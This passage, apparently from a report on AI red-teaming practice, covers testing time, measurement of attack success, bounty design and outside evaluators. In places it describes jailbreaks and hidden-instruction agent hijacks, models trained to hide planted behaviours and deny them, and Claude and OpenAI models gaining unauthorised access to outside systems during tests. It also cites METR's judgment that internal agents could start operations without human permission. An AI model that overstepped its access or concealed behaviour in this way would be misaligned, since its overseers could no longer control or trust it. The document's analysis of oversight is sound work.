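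Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates the loss, because GPT-4 was a large step and testers could reuse some of what they had built for it. But automation doesn't give a human specialist more time to think of a new attack. The reports don't show that a product team imposed the cuts. OpenAI was racing several competitors, and everyone there may have been in a hurry. Whether the pressure came from a product team or the whole company matters for assigning blame, but it makes little difference to what a tester can do in four days.

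The pace had increased again by July 2026. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly". Chen was describing the frequency of releases rather than the length of testing, but a shorter cycle leaves less time for long tests.

### OpenAI moves its safety teams

Chen's memo also announced a reorganisation in which OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen argued that safety work needed to be part of model development, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models,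 products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so its job overlapped with a red team's but was broader. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

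Despite the denial, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas of risk, including biology and cybersecurity. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a view of all the risks. OpenAI replied that the leaders of this work all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, which would mean that at least one person had that view. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the aim as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development. It also quotes a source who described growing anxiety among staff that the company wasn't focused enough.

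Some of the other changes have less to do with red teaming than the headlines imply. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI broke up its seven-person "mission alignment" team in February 2026, but that team's job was to promote the company's mission, not to attack its products. The loss of experienced people may matter more. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

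Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's lobbyists influenced what its researchers could appropriately publish, and that people focused on safety were "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one former employee's view, but readers of the published research couldn't detect this kind of influence.

A change of reporting line can make it easier for a product team to control its red team, but it doesn't show that anyone softened a finding. OpenAI can also cite its decision to pause GPT-6 Astra over cybersecurity risks, which seems to have come after the July reorganisation. The reports also don't show that OpenAI's testers are less independent than those at other AI companies, whose staff may just talk to journalists less.

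### The case for closeness

Ren, Cheon and Li also want red teaming to take place throughout development, which makes Chen's argument for integration harder to dismiss as an excuse. Like the Defense Science Board, they want testers to start before the money is spent. If testers had examined the plans for the weather forecasting system, engineers might have changed its architecture before building it.

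Closeness to the product team can also speed up repairs. Several participants in the study both attacked systems and helped to defend them. A tester at a fashion company said her team captured evidence of each fault and worked out where and how to fix it. At the company with the therapy app, testers who saw signs of distress in a user could arrange for a counsellor to step in, whereas a contractor might only have recorded the conversation as a finding.

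Familiarity with a system also saves time. An outsider may spend the first week of a two-week exercise learning how an agent handles its memory, which someone who works with the engineers already knows.

Starting early makes the launch date less of a constraint but gives friendships and shared assumptions longer to develop. A tester who helped to design a defence may also be reluctant to show that it doesn't work. A company could reduce this problem by dividing a permanent team. Some members would advise the engineers during the design, while others stayed away until they could attack a working version, and the two groups would swap roles for the next product. The second group would need extra time to learn the system, so this arrangement would suit a team of ten better than a team of three.

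### Rotation, outside members and logged dissent

None of the usual remedies works against every kind of capture, and the interviews didn't test any of them. Rotation breaks up friendships, but a new tester whose salary depends on the head of product is under the same pressure as the old one. An engineer who rotates in from the product team also brings that team's assumptions, and may be as wary of challenging a future boss as the engineer in the Defense Science Board's example. A large enough company could avoid both problems by rotating people between different products.

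Outside members can help a red team notice assumptions that insiders share. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that AI companies then fixed before release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But outsiders depend on the company too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluators usually get access because a company has invited or paid them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases.

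A company can give up some of that control in advance. It can pay outside testers from a budget that the product team doesn't manage, and agree the scope and a minimum number of testing days before anyone knows whether the product will be late. The days should be counted from when the testers receive a working version, and the count should restart if engineers make a major change. At the hypothetical shop, a late handover on 22 May would then delay the launch instead of shortening the test. Because a delay would lose the shop some sales, it would have to commit to these terms early and give someone outside the product team the power to enforce them.

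When a team logs dissent, each tester rates the seriousness of a finding before the team discusses it, and the final report includes any disagreement that remains. A manager can still overrule a tester but can't make the report look unanimous. Under this system, the staff who felt that something was slightly off about OpenAI's GPT-4o update could have recorded their doubts, even without a test score to support them.

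If the company attaches names to objections, executives can question the person who objected, but that person may worry about their next promotion. Removing the names offers little protection in a team of four, where everybody can guess who wrote what. Testers might also protect themselves by objecting to everything, until executives stop reading the objections. Asking each objector to describe a test that would settle the matter should discourage this and give the company a way to act on the objection. A log of dissent doesn't help with shared assumptions, because if the whole team has overlooked the delivery notes, nobody will record an objection about them.

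## How should red teams be measured and rewarded?

A company should choose carefully how it measures its red team's work, because testers and engineers will adapt to whatever earns them praise or money.

### Why counting findings misleads

Suppose one tester at the hypothetical shop spends a month discovering that customers can trigger refunds by typing instructions into a delivery note. A colleague spends the same month recording 40 ways to make the assistant swear. If the shop rates testers by their number of findings, the colleague scores 40 times higher.

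Paying for each finding makes this worse, and with AI a plausible report now takes almost no effort to write. According to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026), Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software, and technology companies complain that badly researched, AI-generated reports make real weaknesses harder to spot. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood of reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

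A low count may mean that the product is safe or that the team is weak. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a higher rate *p* or a lower rate *q*. If testers send *n* independent prompts and see no harmful answer, they should multiply the odds that the rate is *p* rather than *q* by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

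A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench, is strong evidence about common harms. It cuts the odds that a harm occurs in 1 in 100 answers, rather than 1 in 200, by a factor of about 14. But it cuts the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, by only 23%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the result barely changes the odds, although such a harm could happen many times a day in a popular product.

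A skilled team can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose it would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten but a safe one only one time in ten. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed test for the 1-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on Kaur's employer. To interpret a clean result, a company needs to know how often its red team would find an existing flaw and how often it raises false alarms.

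### Attack success rates

Many red teams report the share of attacks that succeed, but that share depends on how hard the testers tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The researchers who ran that comparison generated 392 responses per request with the first method and judged the most promising, but generated only one with the second. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

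Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama 2 model, 50 times each, on a setting that made its responses vary widely. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

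Errors by the judge can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Another problem is that some test requests aren't harmful. One set of supposedly forbidden questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

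A success rate is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same product, tested with the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Even then, somebody has to check that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. A single success still proves that a weakness exists, which may be all the engineers need to know.

### Measuring effort and repairs

Other measures account for how much work an attack takes and what happens to a finding afterwards. They also have faults, which the table lists.

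| Measure | What a company can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time or cost to break a safeguard | How much an attacker would have to invest | Slow or poorly motivated testers make the safeguard look strong |
| Time to repair | Whether findings lead to changes | Engineers may fix the easy flaws first or declare a repair too early |
| Share of repairs that survive a retest | Whether the changes work | Repeating only the original attack rewards narrow repairs |
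| Serious harms that outsiders found first | What the red team overlooked | The number rises when more outsiders look |

Public contests show roughly how long an attack takes. In September 2024 the security company Gray Swan held its first contest on its Arena, where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants broke the least protected models within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually broken within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break.

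In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody won. The estimate is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases it on activity records and a survey in which participants may have overstated their time, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

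The number of harms that outsiders find first shows what a red team missed, but it also depends on how many outsiders are looking, which a company can change without changing the team. Microsoft paid bounties to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). With more people looking, outsiders would probably have found more flaws that the red team missed, even if the team was as good as before.

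One way to discourage people from chasing a single number is to publish several. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated attacker on six:

- how many different, confirmed flaws it finds per unit of time
- how many of six categories of threat they cover
- how serious they are
- how many are false alarms, which experts estimate by checking a sample
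- how often the attack works again
- how much the flaws differ from ones already known

The tester who found the delivery-note flaw would do better on severity and novelty than the colleague with 40 rude words.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws by having two teams search the same version of a product without talking to each other. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, including 12 that A also found. A has then found 40% of B's findings. If those findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, A has found about 40% of everything, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

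Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the first catch, put it back, and count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

The method underestimates the number of flaws if the teams think alike. Suppose they trained together and use the same tools, so 20 of their findings overlap. The formula now gives a total of 60, and the teams have found 50 different flaws, so only ten seem to remain. If there are really 100, the company has missed 50.

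Even teams that have never met can produce this error, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose 25 of the 100 flaws are so obvious that both teams always find them. Team A also finds 15 of the 75 obscure ones and team B finds five, with one in common by chance. The teams' totals are still 40 and 30, but the overlap is 26. The formula then gives a total of about 46. The teams have found 44, so about two seem to remain, when the real number is 56. The company can reduce this error by applying the formula to the obscure flaws alone, where 15 × 5 / 1 gives the correct 75. But an estimate that depends on a single shared flaw is unreliable, since with two it would have been about 38.

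The opposite error occurs when the teams divide up the work. If one tests the refund tool and the other tests the chat, they will share few findings, and the formula will greatly overstate the total. In the original example, the overlap could easily have been nine or 15 by chance instead of 12, which would have made the estimated total 133 or 80. A small overlap between teams with the same assignment suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, but a large overlap may only show that the teams are similar.

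Automated attackers make it easy to repeat a search for weaknesses, but running the same attacker twice is a poor substitute for using independent teams. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested older AI models repeatedly against the same insecure computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite took full control in 85% of its attempts, but it concentrated on attacks through the web and never reused a stolen password on another service. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 attempts. A company that chose its attacker by success rate would pick Gemini Flash-Lite, although GPT-4o-mini would probably show it more of the ways in.

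### Planting known flaws

A company can also test its red team by planting flaws in a copy of the product. Suppose it plants 20, and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 flaws that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 60% of the natural flaws, so the product has about 50 of these and the testers have missed about 20. This is the two-team formula, with the people who planted the flaws as the first team.

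In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in AI models on a larger scale. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models.

An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and gave up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With only an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had the suspect model continue many varied text openings written by another model.

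Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped the investigator less than the best external tools did. One internal tool, which altered the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Greater access therefore doesn't guarantee a better result if the investigator can't use it well. A human team, or a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, might have used the same tools better.

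The results also depended heavily on which behaviour the researchers had planted and how they had planted it. With the chat interface, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Giving it transcripts from another auditing program raised the count for deference to 41 and lowered the count for animal welfare to 37. Behaviours were easier to find in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on example conversations.

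A company could therefore make its red team look excellent by planting easy flaws. The FAA's field offices did something like this when they put fake bombs in uncluttered bags. Planting flaws one at a time can also make a team look better than it is. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well older AI models found known security flaws in code. One model found 91% of the flaws in files with a single flaw, but only 39% in files with nine. Across the study, models typically found three or four of the nine, as if they stopped searching after an initial success.

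The people who plant the flaws should therefore model them on real incidents, vary their difficulty and keep them secret from the testers. They should also include some copies without planted flaws, because a team that reports every product as dangerous would otherwise get full marks. They should not plant flaws in the version customers use, because someone might forget to remove them.

### What bounties pay for

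A salaried tester earns the same for a month on one deep weakness as for a month on 40 trivial ones, so they can follow an idea that may lead nowhere. But they also get paid if they stop looking hard. A contractor on a fixed fee is similarly tempted to stop once the report looks respectable, and has a reason not to upset a client who may offer more work. Bounty hunters have the strongest incentive to find something, although the company decides which findings earn a bounty.

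Current bounties pay far more for some flaws than for others. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the new rates for OpenAI's ordinary security programme. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate programme for AI safety flaws, which pays up to $7,500 according to the journalist Tom Quinn. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the main reward in its private programme on biological risks. The table compares these rewards with the rate for Microsoft's AI assistant, as reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*.

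| Programme | Highest reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical flaw; other critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | $7,500 | For example, a hidden instruction that hijacks somebody's agent at least half the time |
| OpenAI biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak; partial successes may earn less |
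| Microsoft Copilot | $30,000 | A security flaw in the assistant |

A tester who could look for either a security flaw or an agent hijack has a financial reason to choose the security flaw. The rule that a hijack must work at least half the time saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that matter. An instruction that works on one agent in five would hijack 2,000 of the 10,000 agents that read it. A tester who finds such an attack may keep it private while trying to make it more reliable, which leaves users exposed in the meantime.

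An all-or-nothing prize has a similar effect. Someone who can get the model to answer half of OpenAI's biology questions has to choose between reporting now for a smaller, discretionary award and waiting in the hope of winning $50,000. Publishing a fixed award for partial success would make early reporting more attractive.

OpenAI's new security terms correct some of these problems. The company pays more for a well-documented report because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix the flaw. It also raised bounties from the previous 30 days to the new rates, so recent reporters didn't lose money by reporting before the change. But its temporary bonuses for new features could draw people away from older products or tempt them to save a finding for the next campaign.

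Bounties work best for flaws that someone can demonstrate and fix one at a time. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023 OpenAI left model safety problems out of its first bug bounty programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since become more willing to pay for them, but its public safety programme still excludes general jailbreaks.

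The total a company pays in bug bounties is a poor measure of how safe its products are. Microsoft paid a record sum of more than $20 million for 2,531 reports across all its products in the year to June 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to a new policy of paying for more kinds of flaw. Average earnings per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $35,000. One researcher published working attacks before Microsoft had agreed to disclosure, alleging that the company had mishandled reports and withheld payment. Whether or not the allegations are true, a bounty program depends on outsiders trusting the company to judge their work fairly.

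Offering money also doesn't immediately produce skilled testers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest on hijacking agents. The best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for fooling chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best participants to do paid testing.

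### Legal protection for outsiders

Some outsiders test AI products without any contract or bounty. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of punishment distorts what these testers study and publish. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited things that testers have to do, such as asking for dangerous content, and companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning. Losing an account prevents a researcher from finishing a study, and researchers may also worry that they will be sued if they publish.

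The paper describes the results from the experience of its 23 authors, many of whom do this kind of research, and of their colleagues. Some researchers choose milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others share a serious finding only with close contacts. Companies offer special access to selected researchers, but the paper reports its authors' strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped.

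One proposal is for companies to give testers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Since criminals could claim to be researchers, a company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

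The technical protection matters because a promise not to sue does little for someone who has already lost their account. The evidence comes from informal discussions, so it doesn't show how many studies fear has prevented, and companies' terms may have changed since March 2024. But if outsiders are afraid to report flaws, a company's count of the harms they found before its red team did will be low, and the team will look better than it is.

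Bounties don't fully solve this, because they often require testers to keep quiet about what they find. OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement, and so do Gray Swan's private contests, some of which use models without safeguards. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the same agreement could also prevent a tester from telling the public that the company ignored the finding.

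### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers the best evidence on how pay affects an inspector's honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some audit reports cost only 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

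The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, including 73% that were just within it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
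- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within a limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

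The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest plants in the group improved. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. 3ie, which helped to fund the study, reports that the regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent.

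The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned the bonuses at random. They also argue that the changes support one another. Random checks, for example, would do less good if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

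### Would it work for AI evaluators?

A similar conflict of interest arises when an AI company chooses and pays an outside evaluator, because the evaluator risks losing the next contract. Paying evaluators from a central fund that every AI company contributes to could remove that threat, and so could having an outside body assign them.

The pressure would probably affect AI evaluators differently, though. Gujarat's auditors falsified numbers, but an AI evaluator can please a client without writing anything false, by agreeing to a narrow scope or stopping early. The Gujarat experiment did not measure that kind of leniency, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results.

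Back-checks would also need to change. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but repeating an evaluator's tests would not show whether the evaluator had missed flaws. A second team would have to search the same version of the model, or someone would have to plant flaws in it beforehand. The company would need to preserve that version, since an update could make an honest evaluator look careless. Bonuses could then depend on the share of planted flaws that an evaluator found, with a deduction for false alarms.

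Random assignment needs enough evaluators who are roughly interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and their work followed a standard format. But few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so an AI company could start with random assignment for more routine work, such as testing whether an agent obeys hidden instructions.

An honest report also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. The year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the study. Without a similar threat, better pay might make reports on AI models more truthful but leave the models no safer. The industry has not yet settled how to fund evaluators. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

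### What the product team stands to lose

A well-paid red team can still find the same flaw every year if the people who have to fix it gain nothing by doing so. At the hypothetical shop, the refund flaw involves the supplier's model, the shop's own instructions to it, and the payment system. The people responsible for each part can reasonably say that someone else should fix it. The shop therefore needs to make one named person responsible for getting each finding fixed, even if other people do most of the work.

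Neither the owner nor anyone responsible for the launch date should have the final say on leaving the flaw unfixed. Someone who would answer for the losses, such as the head of finance when the flaw involves refunds, is better placed to decide. That person should accept the risk in writing and for a limited time, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent by default.

Before anyone knows what the testers will find, the shop should set rules for when a release must wait for a repair. If strangers can take money, the launch could wait until the red team has attacked the repaired version and failed. For a less serious flaw, the shop might launch with refunds limited to €20 and allow a month to finish the repair. Blocking the launch for every finding would treat a swear word as seriously as a theft and put the testers under great pressure to find nothing.

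Under these rules, teams will argue instead about how serious each finding is, so the product team shouldn't decide that alone either. Its bonus also shouldn't depend on having few open findings, because the easiest way to earn it would be to dispute reports or close them early. A bonus for repairs that pass a retest is harder to game, provided the red team chooses which variations to try.

The source of the bounty money matters for the same reason. If each valid report costs the product team $30,000, its managers have a reason to reject reports and discourage outsiders from looking. A central budget removes that reason, much as the central fund did for Gujarat's auditors. The product team should still pay for repairs from its own budget, so that its engineers have a reason to invite the red team in early when a flaw would cost less to prevent than to fix.

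## Who checks a company's own red team?

Even if a permanent red team is skilled, well paid and free to criticise, people outside the company have only the company's word for what the team found. Outsiders may also notice weaknesses that the team and its colleagues have learned to overlook. For both reasons, some AI companies now let independent evaluators examine internal models and records, and lawmakers have begun to ask for outside checks.

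In the public version of a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version and found that it expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only readers of the private version could tell how close the estimate was to two.

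The prospect of an outside check can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, an outside organisation, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

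### How much should outsiders see?

An outside evaluator with a user account and one week can't do the same work as a permanent team with internal tools. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the range between these two cases in terms of three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

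With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The company may also give them a version without safeguards. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal activity.

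The difference between black-box and grey-box access matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model begins a forbidden answer to a request once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester would have to send the request about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a grey-box tester could read the probability of that opening after a single request.

Information about a model helps evaluators interpret its behavior. If it doesn't answer a dangerous question, for example, the system prompt may show whether it can't answer or was instructed not to. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to see the company's own test results, its safeguards and what went into the training data. They combine access and information into three levels, and match these to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code does not define those standards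 in detail.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

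The Code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, twice what evaluators had for Mythos 5.1 and about four times what they had for two Claude models in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. A company that provides a thousand pages of documents but only five days for testing still allows little scrutiny. But a 20-day test also gives engineers more time to change the model before launch.

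The levels are a proposal based on published research and discussions with experts. Nobody has yet had equally good teams examine the same model at AL1, AL2 and AL3 and counted what each found. The AuditBench experiment showed that evaluators also need the skill to use what a company gives them.

### What access costs

Deep access creates security risks. An evaluator might learn how a company built its model or where its safeguards are weak, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Evaluators are also targets. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

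Outside help can also go wrong without an attacker. All four Claude incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. These measures are sensible, but they also give the company more control over the evaluator. A researcher who tests a public chatbot can publish the results without permission, although the company may close their account. An evaluator who works in the company's office, on its equipment,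 has agreed to its terms and can't do the next assessment unless the company invites them back.

### One assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR tried an alternative to both permanent internal teams and pre-release exercises. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The assessment covered each company as a whole, including how it used and monitored its agents. METR designed the assessment so that it could be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to launch a product.

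Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

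Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its reports to a company for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Other terms favoured the companies. Until a company approved METR's use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. If companies were most likely to leave when their results looked bad, the published findings would be too reassuring.

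The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It stated that nothing important was missing, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

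These admissions make the report more credible, and they also describe a mild form of capture. METR itself, not a product manager, shortened the tests and softened the wording because it wanted the companies to take part again.

Assessing a whole company has a clear advantage over testing one model at its launch. A company may use a powerful agent internally for months before it releases anything, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls periodic assessment of companies much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual check at release. METR tentatively planned a second round of assessment for late 2026, but its list of publications up to 5 November does not include one.

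Testing for a month every half-year or so also leaves long gaps, and an assessment of agents inside a company might not reveal that a customer's shopping assistant can issue false refunds. It could show whether the company has a working system for finding and repairing such faults, so it would be a useful check on a permanent red team but a poor replacement for one.

### Reading the company's own case

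METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, looking for flaws in the company's argument. It published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first review, METR (2025), covered the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR found the redactions in the public version of the company's report justified on balance. For the next review, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted report. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak.

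The third review was less favorable to Anthropic. In February 2026, the company had argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. After Anthropic prepared changes, METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them. Readers can therefore compare METR's opinion before and after the company responded, which is rare in this field.

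For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence private.

This kind of review requires little from the company and can quickly expose a weak argument. But the company chooses which risks to write about and supplies most of the evidence, so a reviewer can accept its entire argument about sabotage without learning that its customer service bot leaks addresses.

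### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team had six people, with company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

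Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Dangerous behaviour may appear inside the company long before a release, much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, has an interest in the argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

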